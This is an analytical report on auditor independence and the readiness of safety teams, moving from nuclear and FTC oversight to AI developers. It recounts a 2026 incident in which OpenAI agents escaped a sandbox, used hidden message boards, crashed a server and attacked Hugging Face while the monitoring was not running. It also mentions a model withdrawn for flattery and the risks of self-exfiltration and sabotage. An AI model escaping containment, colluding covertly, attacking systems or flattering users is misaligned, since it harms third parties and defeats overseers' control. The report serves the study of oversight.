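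Roque also testified that he felt the FTC was trying to "influence the outcome of the engagement before it had started". FTC staff gave EY a list of procedures they expected it to carry out, and he understood that they expected it to find deficiencies. When an FTC lawyer asked him to confirm that nobody had directed him to reach a conclusion, he replied that there had been suggestions of the expected outcome. The House Judiciary Committee (2023) published more of his testimony, in which he recalled the FTC insisting that EY would produce a report: "this is absolutely what you will do". The committee's majority had already accused the FTC of harassing Musk, so it had a motive to choose the most damaging passages.

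The testimony supports both sides' complaints. Swift (2023), in *Twitter's pitched regulatory battle with US FTC revealed in deposition by auditor*, wrote that the testimony showed chaos inside the company and pressure on EY. Roque was speaking under oath, but as a partner in a firm that had just resigned from a difficult job. He attributed the resignation to timing, staff shortages and executive turnover, rather than to the FTC's conduct.

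Musk's company asked the court to end or change its settlement, arguing in part that the FTC had compromised EY's independence. The judge refused in November 2023 because the court had no power to change an FTC order, and did not decide whether the FTC's pressure on EY was improper.

The FTC's two kinds of request should be judged differently. A regulator that knows a company has lost much of its security staff has good reason to tell the assessor to examine the effects of that loss. The NRC similarly approved the overseer's plan at Millstone. Telling the assessor what result to expect is harder to justify, even if the forecast is reasonable, because the assessor may need that regulator's approval for its next job. The FTC could have avoided much of the dispute by putting its requests in writing, copying the company, and leaving out any forecast.

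FTI Consulting replaced EY with the FTC's approval. X Corp. says in its *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside* (2026) that FTI has completed two assessments and found no material breach of the order in the latest. That assessment covers May 2023 to May 2025, so it begins after the winter in which EY could not get started. X cites it in asking the FTC to end the order, which the company says has cost almost $17 million. Readers would need FTI's full report to judge how thorough the tests were. The FTC asked for public comments on the petition in June 2026.

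### Inspectors who stay at the plant

The NRC's resident inspectors have the fewest financial ties of any reviewers in the table. The agency hires them, decides what they inspect and can order a plant to act. Because they are there on ordinary days, the owner cannot prepare the whole plant for them as it might for an annual visit. They can also read the control-room log after a night when something went wrong, or notice that the same supervisor has covered three weekends in a row.

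Inspectors based at a nuclear site can become too familiar with the people they inspect. They may spend years with the same managers, live in the same small town and send their children to the same schools. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has traditionally moved inspectors after at most seven years at a site. It also restricts employees' investments in the companies it regulates and warns inspectors against social ties that could compromise their objectivity or appear to.

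Seven years is long enough for inspectors to develop the familiarity that was associated with fewer recorded violations in the factory study. A much shorter limit would also have drawbacks, as the Coast Guard's frequent reassignment of ship inspectors showed. The NRC's compromise works better if visiting inspectors who do not know the plant regularly examine the same areas as the resident inspectors and compare findings with them.

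The NRC had resident inspectors at Davis-Besse while boric acid was collecting on the plant's coolers and clogging its filters. The agency could have connected these signs but did not. People who see a deposit grow slowly may come to think of it as normal, and an inspector with a full programme of required checks may never ask where it came from.

A resident inspector can judge unusually well how a team works from week to week and whether the people on shift match the roster, but judges less well the conditions that everyone at the site has grown used to. Evaluators embedded at AI developers face the same difficulty, usually without the legal right of entry that protects an NRC inspector.

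### How to report an audit without full independence

A reviewer with ties to the firm should first answer the seven questions in the table, so that readers know who controlled each part of the audit. A statement like "The company paid for this review" is too vague to help. It matters far more whether the company also picked the interviewees or could have ended the contract halfway through.

The next step is to claim less.

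| What the firm controlled | Claim to avoid | Claim the evidence may support |
|---|---|---|
| The choice of interviewees | Staff have no serious concerns | These people raised these concerns |
| The date of the exercise | The team can respond at any hour | This crew responded in 12 minutes on an announced date |
| Access to records or shifts | Staffing is adequate | These posts were filled on the shifts examined |
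| The reviewer's next contract | An overall grade of "good" | Dated counts and timings that others can check |
| Comments on the draft | The findings are the reviewer's alone | The findings, with each comment and change attached |

The team cut from 14 people to 11 was left short of specialists. A consultant who hopes to work for the company again should report that the specialists supplied 128 of the 168 hours their post needed each week, that two colleagues had begun to qualify, and that nobody from the audit saw a night shift. The consultant should not call the team "broadly ready subject to training", because "broadly" is too vague to verify. An outsider with the roster could check the 128-hour figure in an afternoon.

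A tie also affects some findings more than others. If a reviewer has reason to please the firm, its criticism deserves more trust than its praise, so the BP panel's severity counts in its favour. If an assessor is under pressure from a regulator that expects deficiencies, a clean result is more convincing than a critical one. Readers can adjust for this only if they know which result the reviewer was under pressure to reach. A reviewer can also include a few harmless criticisms to make a lenient report look tough.

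If a reviewer publishes the raw evidence, others can draw their own conclusions. For a readiness audit, this would include the duty roster, when people answered a test call, the recording of an exercise, and how many interviewees reported each problem. The Boeing panel's findings on retaliation would have been more useful with interviewee counts. Companies will often object that the material is confidential, as Boeing did with its documents, and sometimes they will be right. The reviewer can then give the evidence to the regulator, or to a second reviewer bound by the same confidentiality rules, and publish a list of what it contains.

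A second reviewer should then repeat part of the work, and the firm should not choose the reviewer or the part. Interviews are a good place to start. Suppose 8 of a team's 40 members have seen a manager override a safety decision. If the firm picks 10 people for interview, it can easily leave out all 8, whereas a random draw of 10 would miss them all only about 8 per cent of the time. The people drawn should be able to speak to the second reviewer without a briefing from the firm's lawyers.

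Finally, the reviewer should list what it asked for and did not get, with dates. An audit that stops early needs a public report as much as one that finishes, because otherwise a firm could escape a bad verdict by denying the auditor time and staff until the auditor gives up. "Unable to determine" is a legitimate result, and GAO's auditors said much the same about FEMA's knowledge of its own workforce. But a regulator should not treat that result as a pass. A firm that wants to make further cuts should have to wait until someone with the power to enter the site has completed the audit.

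## Safety teams at AI developers and what outside reviews have examined

Outside evaluators have tested many AI models but have rarely checked whether a developer's safety team has the people, skills and authority to act on the results. Such a check would be useful even before a model goes on sale, because developers use new models for their own work before then, and a model can do harm while staff are still testing it.

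### What the teams do

Companies set thresholds for the dangerous abilities that their safety staff test for. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, has a threshold for models that could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree make and use chemical or biological weapons. Testers have to get the model to perform as well as it can, because a poor score may only mean that they set the task badly. The staff then judge whether the safeguards are strong enough. These include classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. Testers try to get past them as an attacker would.

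Other staff monitor how the company uses its own models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a nonprofit grades developers on safety, includes OpenAI's account of how one of its models reviews the work of its coding agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. The model alerts staff to actions that may break security rules or go against the user's wishes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers similar monitoring and a review before staff start using a new model. When something goes wrong, the safety team may have to help restrict or withdraw a model at any hour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists incident response alongside containing models during research and monitoring them in use.

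Safety staff usually advise on a release and leave the decision to executives. At Anthropic, the chief executive decides together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's scaling policy. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group assesses risks and safeguards, but the company's leaders can overrule it.

Model testers, unlike a nuclear plant's emergency crew, work to a release schedule. If there are too few of them, they will test late or in a hurry. They may also do longer-term research, which can compete with testing when a release is due.

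### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) says the team had also designed ways to contain those risks. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) reports the same denial. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

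In both accounts, the work is divided by subject among senior staff, with separate people responsible for cybersecurity and biological risks. OpenAI added that it had a leader for AI self-improvement (models that speed up AI research) and that all these leaders reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The disagreement is therefore over whether these people and their staff still count as a team.

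It is unclear whether anyone lost their job. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* referred to staff cuts ahead of a stock market listing, but Constantin wrote that nobody appeared to have been dismissed. An update to Constantin's article acknowledged that it was a mistake to first publish it without a comment from OpenAI.

OpenAI has reorganised its safety work several times. In 2024 it dissolved its AGI Readiness team and its Superalignment team, which studied how to control future AI systems. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that the company merged safety and research under a new vice president in July 2026, as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving. Its ethics chief and chief futurist also left around this time.

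Dividing the work by subject could help if it brings biologists closer to the engineers who build safeguards against biological misuse. Constantin objected that no single team now saw the whole picture. OpenAI wrote in its answers to the Future of Life Institute that a model with strong hacking skills and the ability to work alone for long periods might copy itself out of the company or sabotage research. A cybersecurity group could measure the hacking skills and another group the autonomy without either assessing the combination. As head of safety, Jain could assess both together if she has the time and staff.

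An outsider could settle whether readiness fell by comparing the weeks before and after the change:

- the hours that specialists spent on preparedness work each week;
- the number of people able to run the tests in each subject;
- the time it took to test the last model before the change and the first one after it;
- who combined the results into one judgement, and who did so when that person was away;
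- whether the subject leaders could halt a test or delay a release, and whose permission they needed.

OpenAI's statement gives none of these facts, which matter more than whether the company still calls the group a team. A one-third drop in specialist hours, for example, would be a loss even if the group kept its name.

### xAI and safety as everyone's job

The Future of Life Institute gave xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, an overall grade of F. It found no evidence of "a meaningful safety team" at the company and no procedure linking dangerous test results to release decisions. Musk has answered such criticism by saying that safety is everyone's job.

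xAI did not answer the institute's survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). This makes the institute's finding weaker than it sounds, because a company can have a safety team that outsiders cannot see. Musk's reply also has some merit, since engineers who leave safety to a separate department may take less care themselves.

But making everyone responsible for safety does not ensure that a company has specialists or that anyone is on call. At La Porte, everyone had a reason to want a safe plant, but the emergency team had no one who knew the unit. An auditor could test Musk's claim by asking xAI who would answer an alert on a Sunday night and whether that person could shut a model down.

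### What laws and company policies require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, has the most direct provision on resources. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give the people responsible for managing the most serious risks appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. The code does not specify how much of each is appropriate, so a reviewer would need something like the British nuclear industry's staffing baseline to judge whether a company had complied.

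California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, holds companies to safety frameworks that they write themselves, so what it requires of a safety team depends heavily on the company's framework. New York has a similar law, the RAISE Act. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) compared the risks these rules cover and found that both state laws fully covered information security but only partly covered deliberate misuse and unintended behaviour by AI systems, while the EU code fully covered all three. A company can address all of these risks in its documents and still have too few people to do the work.

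Companies can also leave their more demanding promises out of the document that the law enforces. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU code. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's move away from full nonprofit control, compared it with the company's older Preparedness Framework. The older document makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient, and it applies to models used inside the company. The newer one omits this responsibility and mostly covers models released to outsiders. So if OpenAI weakened the group's role, it might violate its own policy but not the framework that exposes it to penalties.

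Anthropic also has a separate framework for legal compliance. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi quotes Nathan Calvin's complaint that this framework places no binding requirements on models used internally. Under Anthropic's voluntary policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer must oversee "the allocation of sufficient resources". The policy does not define "sufficient", and the same officer approves decisions to develop and release models. The officer may know better than anyone what the safety staff need, but must judge whether they have enough while also being responsible for decisions that a shortage could delay.

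### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how confident an auditor can be in the findings about a company. At higher levels, the auditor sees more and relies less on the company's word. The cost figures are the researchers' own rough estimates.

| Level | Length and cost | What auditors see of the organisation | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
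| 1: Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Organisation chart, list of key staff, interviews about reporting lines | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| 2: Moderate | Several months; about $1 million or more | Decision records, past incidents, interviews with safety, security, policy and product staff | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
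| 3: High | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any process or decision, all relevant staff, internal messages about safety | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| 4: Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Full access for several separate audit teams, with inspections and interviews at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Suppose a company's organisation chart shows a head of biological testing and a deputy, but the deputy has spent the past six months on a commercial product. A level 1 auditor would probably see both names on the chart and find no problem. A level 2 auditor might learn where the deputy had been working by interviewing product staff, if the auditor happened to sample that area. A level 3 auditor could read messages about the shortage and follow the next release decision as staff made it. A level 4 inspector could arrive with little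 warning and find out who was doing the tests that day.

The researchers recommended level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they expected level 2 to become practical by the middle of the year, level 3 possibly in early 2027 and level 4 possibly in late 2027. Several work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could gain from more demand for audits, which is a reason to be careful with their case for spending more, but they are candid about what each level would miss.

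An audit at a high level could still find a safety team unready, because the level reflects the auditor's access and confidence in the findings. The methods listed for the four levels include interviews, inspections and reviews of past decisions, but no timed emergency exercise, so whoever commissions a readiness audit would need to add one.

### Whether outsiders have tested a team

No published outside review appears to have tested the staffing, skills, authority and response time of an AI developer's safety team. The closest reviews rely on companies' own answers or on public documents.

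For the Future of Life Institute's index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Five of the nine companies responded to the institute's survey, which asked how many full-time technical staff worked in each safety research team. Only the Chinese company Z.ai gave a figure, "10+", for a team that works on immediate product safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams or areas of work but gave no headcounts. Even a full set of numbers would have been hard to compare, because companies may differ on whether they count engineers who build content filters.

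The institute also asked companies whether they had held a live emergency drill in the past year, whether they had tested withdrawing a model worldwide within 12 hours, and whether they had a response plan with a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster. Z.ai ticked every option. Anthropic referred the institute to its published policies. OpenAI described response leads and on-call rotations, and said it had withdrawn an update to its GPT-4o model in 2025 because the model had become too flattering.

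OpenAI's example is better evidence than a ticked box because the company withdrew the update. It shows that OpenAI could reverse a release, though not that the staff on duty could recognise a more dangerous problem in time. Z.ai's emergency system may be excellent, but the institute did not test it by watching a drill or phoning anyone on the roster. The survey is most useful as a list of claims for an auditor to check.

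Reviews of whether companies follow their own policies come closer to examining a safety team's work. Anthropic promises in its policy to have an outside review of its main procedural commitments about once a year. The review is meant to cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", and no result appears to be public.

Anthropic (2026) publishes a procedural review that it carried out itself in 2024. The company found that it had finished one round of model tests three days after the three-month deadline, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it make several attempts and taking the best one. Anthropic judged that these and two other lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval between tests to six months, saying this would avoid rushed work.

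More time may well have produced better tests. But a readiness reviewer would have asked why the team could not run good tests in three months, and whether it had too few people, too little computing power or an unrealistic deadline. A procedural reviewer would have recorded only that the team missed the old deadline and later met the new one.

Outside reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports judge whether the company's reasoning about its models is sound and whether it has withheld too much from the public. A reviewer can find the reasoning convincing without learning whether the people who wrote it could handle an incident. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) requires an outside review only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant passages removed. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls the "highly capable" threshold a very high bar. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit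 Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also request a review. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of the reports.

The Not For Private Gain coalition examined the staffing of the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board, which oversees the company's safety work and can stop the release of a model. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had formally asked for a delay twice and met no resistance, which is good evidence of its authority. But the committee consists of part-time board members, and the coalition found no public evidence that it had any staff of its own. This is weaker evidence, because a company has no general duty to publish who supports a committee, and the coalition could not look inside OpenAI.

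In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees access much like that of its own risk assessment teams, and they may publish findings about its safety practices and incidents, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported that a separate METR study, published in November, measured how fast Anthropic's research was progressing.

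### The attack on Hugging Face

The best public evidence about a safety team's response time comes from a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a sandbox, an isolated testing environment, and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain assembled a timeline, largely from disclosures by OpenAI and its researchers.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
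|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents that should have been isolated from one another begin using an improvised message board |
| Later in May | A team at OpenAI notices such messages but does not grasp their significance |
| 27 June | Responders trace suspicious activity to a test of hacking skills, but advise that stopping it "was not required" |
| 4 July | The agents crash an internal server, which OpenAI repairs |
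| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| Later in July | About 700 agents take part in an attack on Hugging Face over a weekend |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |

OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models had carried out the attack, and did so only after Hugging Face had made the attack public. The monitoring system that reads models' reasoning was not running on these tests.

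An auditor who only counted safety staff would have learned little of this. People at OpenAI saw early signs and either misunderstood them or thought that the tests could continue, which suggests a problem of judgement or training. The responders may also have lacked authority, or believed they did, but the timeline cannot show whether they thought they would be allowed to stop the tests. The missing monitoring was a gap in coverage, which an auditor could have found by comparing a list of running tests with a list of monitored ones.

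The warnings look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. Odd messages between test programs can have many innocent explanations. The coalition also selected events that supported its case for stronger oversight. Even so, more than six weeks passed between the first use of the message board and the advice not to stop the test, so the responders were not dealing with a sudden emergency.

The attack also came before the reported break-up of the Preparedness team, so the break-up cannot have caused it. If anything, the old arrangement had already failed to catch a serious problem, which gave OpenAI a reason to change it. It is unclear whether dividing the work by subject was a sensible change, since this incident involved both hacking skills and escape from human control.

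### Questions a readiness audit could ask

The following questions are an illustration, adapted from practice in the older industries, and not an established standard for AI developers.

| Subject | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Which incidents must the team handle, how soon and for how long? | Written scenarios with time limits |
| Staffing | Who runs the biological tests if the lead tester is away? | Rosters, leave records and a call to the deputy |
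| Skill | Can the testers find a dangerous ability that the auditor knows a model has? | A trial in which the testers do not know the answer |
| Competing mission | How much time did other work take during the last two releases? | Calendars and task records |
| Authority | When did the team last stop a test or delay a release, and what happened to the people involved? | Decision logs and private interviews |
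| Monitoring | Which internal uses of AI does nobody monitor? | A list of all running agents, compared with monitoring logs |
| Response | How long does it take at 3 a.m. on a Sunday to reach someone who can stop a training run? | An unannounced call, then a timed shutdown of a harmless run |
| Endurance | Can the team deal with a week-long incident and still test the next model? | An exercise held during a busy period |

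The skill trial needs the most preparation because the auditor must have a model whose abilities are already known. The night-time call tests whether staff have the authority to act as well as whether they can be reached, because someone may answer within two minutes but then need approval from an executive who is asleep.

An auditor also has to compare the team's hours with the release schedule. Suppose six testers each spend four days a week testing models and one day on research. Testing a new model takes 60 person-days, and the company allows three weeks for it. The team can supply 72 person-days in that time, so it has enough, with 12 to spare.

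Suppose a second model arrives a week after the first, with its own three-week deadline. Over the four weeks, the team has 96 days available but needs 120. If all six testers gave up their weekly research day, they would have exactly 120, as long as nobody fell ill. The team is ready for one release but not for two close together, so a verdict on its readiness should state the schedule it assumes.

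### Whether a baseline can keep up

Critics could object that AI developers change too fast for such an audit. A nuclear operator can work out its minimum staffing for a reactor that will run for decades, but a team that tests AI models may need different skills within months, and software may take over part of its work. The number of biologists the team needs, for example, may change before an auditor has agreed on it.

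Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, so an auditor who began with the February version would have had to deal with four more before August. By September, OpenAI had gone 17 months without updating its Preparedness Framework, although it had promised to review it at least once a year. When OpenAI decided that its forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the most dangerous level of ability in hacking, the framework still contained no safeguards for models at that level. An audit against the written framework would have tested the team on an outdated task.

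Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings state the conditions under which they hold and lapse when those conditions change. Auditors would periodically examine slow-moving matters such as governance and safety culture, review the company again after a major release or serious incident, and use automated checks for things that change daily. For a safety team, the conditions could include who its specialists are, how many releases are expected each quarter and whom the team reports to. Heidecke's departure and the division of Preparedness work would each have justified a new check.

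An auditor can also calculate the baseline from the work to be done, as in the British nuclear industry, instead of using a fixed number. In the example of the six testers, the auditor could update the verdict in minutes if the tests became longer or the releases more frequent. Some of the work will also hardly change from one model to the next. For example, someone will still need to notice an alert, understand it and have the power to stop the system.

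Automation makes it harder to judge a safety team's readiness from its size. If an AI monitor replaces several human reviewers, the smaller team may be as ready as before, or it may depend on a tool that nobody has switched on for the tests that need it. An auditor could compare the number of alerts the monitor raises each day with the number staff have time to investigate, and could plant a few harmless violations to see whether anyone notices.

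Frequent checks could compete with the team's main work, as the Air Force's nuclear inspections did. An auditor can limit this by repeating only the parts that a change affects. If the head of biological testing leaves, the auditor needs to check who can now run those tests, but needs to time the Sunday-night shutdown again only if the departing head was also on the duty roster.

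## How independent the outside reviewers of AI developers are

Outsiders would usually need an AI developer's permission to read its safety team's duty roster or to time a shutdown at night. During 2026 a few organisations gained access to developers' offices and internal systems, mainly to study models and the tools that monitor them. Some of these organisations now supply embedded evaluators, outside reviewers who work inside a company for weeks or longer. They negotiate their terms with the company they are judging, so their independence depends heavily on what that company will agree to.

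OpenAI has let other organisations test early versions of its models since GPT-4. The companies that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) went further and also shared unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR gave each company a private report, and the companies then decided which of their unpublished information could appear in the public report.

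### Six days at OpenAI

After the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let three researchers investigate how its models had behaved. Two worked for METR and the third, Ryan Greenblatt, for Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the researchers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, mostly about which models took part, what they did and why. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test the models were taking had contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI also chose the period they would examine, 26 June to 13 July, although its models had been using unauthorised message boards since May and continued to compromise its own systems after 13 July.

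The agreement did not allow the review to cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat, so the review left out almost all of the safety staff's work. The researchers could describe what the models did on 8 July, but could not judge whether the people on duty that week should have stopped them.

OpenAI first planned a two-day visit for the METR team, then invited it back twice after the researchers raised questions about the data, for a total of six days. On the first two visits, the researchers worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. A broader search for the third visit brought the total to about 1,300, and METR substantially expanded and revised its report. OpenAI deserves credit for the extra visits and data, which it could have refused. But if the team had left after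 two days, its report would have relied on OpenAI's first selection, and the researchers could not have known how much the missing transcripts would change it.

METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. Three people worked for six days, which is at most 18 person-days, so the credits were worth at least $22,000 per person-day. Few charities could easily afford that, so an evaluator that refuses a fee may still depend on the company's resources.

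The team needed the credits because it used AI agents to read the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. At 250 words a minute, one person would need 100 hours to read a transcript of two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, and about 70 working years to read 1,300 transcripts of that length. Some use of AI was unavoidable, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, did most of the reading. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title as the report, attributed roughly 5 per cent of the activity to that model. Using another developer's model would have avoided this tie, though OpenAI might have objected to showing its data to a rival's model.

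The researchers could not test the main model involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated that model and closed it to its own researchers too, so even an employee's access would not have been enough.

OpenAI could redact anything non-public from METR's report except the general scope and terms of the work. METR wrote that, apart from cases noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and in response METR made corrections and changed the structure, emphasis and tone. A record of each comment and change, like the one the NRC asked for at Diablo Canyon, would have let readers see which changes corrected mistakes and which softened criticism.

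In an unusually frank footnote, METR also wrote that its work relies on "strong working relationships with companies". The researchers knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and this affected their judgement in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions. They stood by their conclusions. The disclosure is to METR's credit, but it is direct evidence that concern about future access can influence a report even when nobody makes a threat.

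Mother Jones criticised the short visit and the reliance on AI agents, calling the result "not exactly a complete study". The magazine disclosed that its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. Its complaint about the length of the visit is still fair, and METR itself listed many of the same limitations.

METR and Redwood also tested OpenAI's monitoring system that summer, on tighter terms. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each sent one researcher between 21 July and 11 August. OpenAI had the researchers accompanied on site and made them use its devices. The company received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary more than two months later. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it removed. The evaluators said they expected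 greater transparency in future.

### The September pledges and three dismissals

In September, company leaders promised outside evaluators more access. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, links to statements supporting embedded evaluators by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk. According to thezvi, Anthropic pledged to give evaluators the same level of access as employees, and Altman then pledged the same for OpenAI. Altman's statement on 12 September used the phrase "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

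The phrase is vague because employees' access varies. An engineer may be able to read source code but not staffing plans, and the reverse may be true of a personnel manager. Most employees can send a colleague a question without asking permission, so being able to do the same is a reasonable minimum test of the pledge.

Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas for outsiders to assess and seven principles for their work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that one principle gave the company time to fix problems before the assessors published them. This delay is hard to justify when assessors find that a team is short of staff, because publication might be what persuades the company to hire.

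OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to thezvi, the ostensible reason was that they had shared information inappropriately in an outside safety collaboration. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni had been working with people at other companies on an agreement to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring.

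In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they did not believe they had ever dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They said OpenAI was developing its rules for the investigation as it went along, and that Korbak had tried to follow the rules in place at the time. By their account, Balesni had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and had kept his managers informed. Wang, they said, had accidentally opened a sensitive email through access to an executive's account that IT had failed to remove, and had reported it within minutes. All three denied leaking a story about new model designs to The Information, a technology news site.

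The two accounts may be partly compatible, since the researchers could have shared material that OpenAI considered off limits while believing they had permission. An outsider would need to see the messages and the rules in force at the time to settle the matter. The three have an interest in defending their conduct, but their complaint about unclear rules matters to evaluators whoever is right. An employee who has just seen METR's main contact lose his job may be reluctant to tell the next evaluator anything awkward.

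Korbak and his colleagues also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to end its work with METR. But METR was among the organisations OpenAI chose in November, though for a narrower task than METR had proposed.

### The November agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | What it examines | A notable limit |
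|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it | OpenAI selects the employees it can interview |
| METR | Misbehaviour by models in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward | The task is narrower than METR proposed |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception | It cannot publish results about models used only inside the company |
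| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's staff have six weeks from early December, and both sides intend to follow this with a longer assessment in early 2027. METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed to a second, broader study of monitoring but have not agreed on its scope.

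Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The team can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

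OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and "other non-public information" from its report, a category that could cover almost anything. Transluce is also banned from publishing results about internal models, which is the more serious restriction. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was internal, so the public could not learn what Transluce found about a model like it. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings and can act on them, but it belongs to the organisation under review and may have no staff of its own to study them.

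Apollo has similar rights to explain the limits of its work. OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. That promise will be hard to check, because a document can be both unfavourable and commercially sensitive, and Apollo would have to judge OpenAI's reason for withholding it without reading it.

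The rules on interviews are stricter. Apollo can suggest people to interview, but OpenAI approves the final list. If anyone else at the company approaches Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee with concerns therefore cannot discuss them privately with the assessors unless OpenAI has already approved it. The overseer at Millstone could pass such concerns to the regulator in confidence.

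Apollo also cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless it establishes the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it in an "attestation". Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that nobody was reading a monitor's alerts at weekends. Apollo could publish this if it found the unread alerts in the logs or if OpenAI confirmed it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and mistaken staff, but it is poorly suited to a readiness audit, where the most useful evidence may be several people separately saying that they are exhausted or afraid to stop a test. By contrast, the Boeing panel could report what employees told it about retaliation without first asking Boeing to confirm it.

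OpenAI includes conflict disclosures and "cool off periods" in its protocols. A cooling-off period that makes assessors wait before taking jobs at OpenAI removes a reason to please the company. One that only kept them from joining a rival for a time would mainly protect OpenAI's secrets and do little for independence.

Goodfire's arrangement looks least like an audit. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs and will publish some of what they learn. thezvi compared this to contract work and cited a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The work may well make models safer, but a firm that helps debug a training run would be reviewing its own work if it later judged whether the run was safe.

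### How the terms compare with the pledge

Critics quickly pointed out that none of this amounted to an employee's access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. Korbak called Altman's phrase "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Transluce itself wrote that its access was not comparable to the "employee-like" standard.

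According to Boise State Public Radio, OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

The reply is only partly convincing. No binding standard exists, and the AI Evaluator Forum's letter calls for much more work on one. But two months earlier, the letter had set out five minimum conditions that OpenAI could measure its terms against. The lack of a standard also does not explain why the company offered less than its chief executive had promised.

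| Condition in the Forum's letter | Terms in November | Met? |
|---|---|---|
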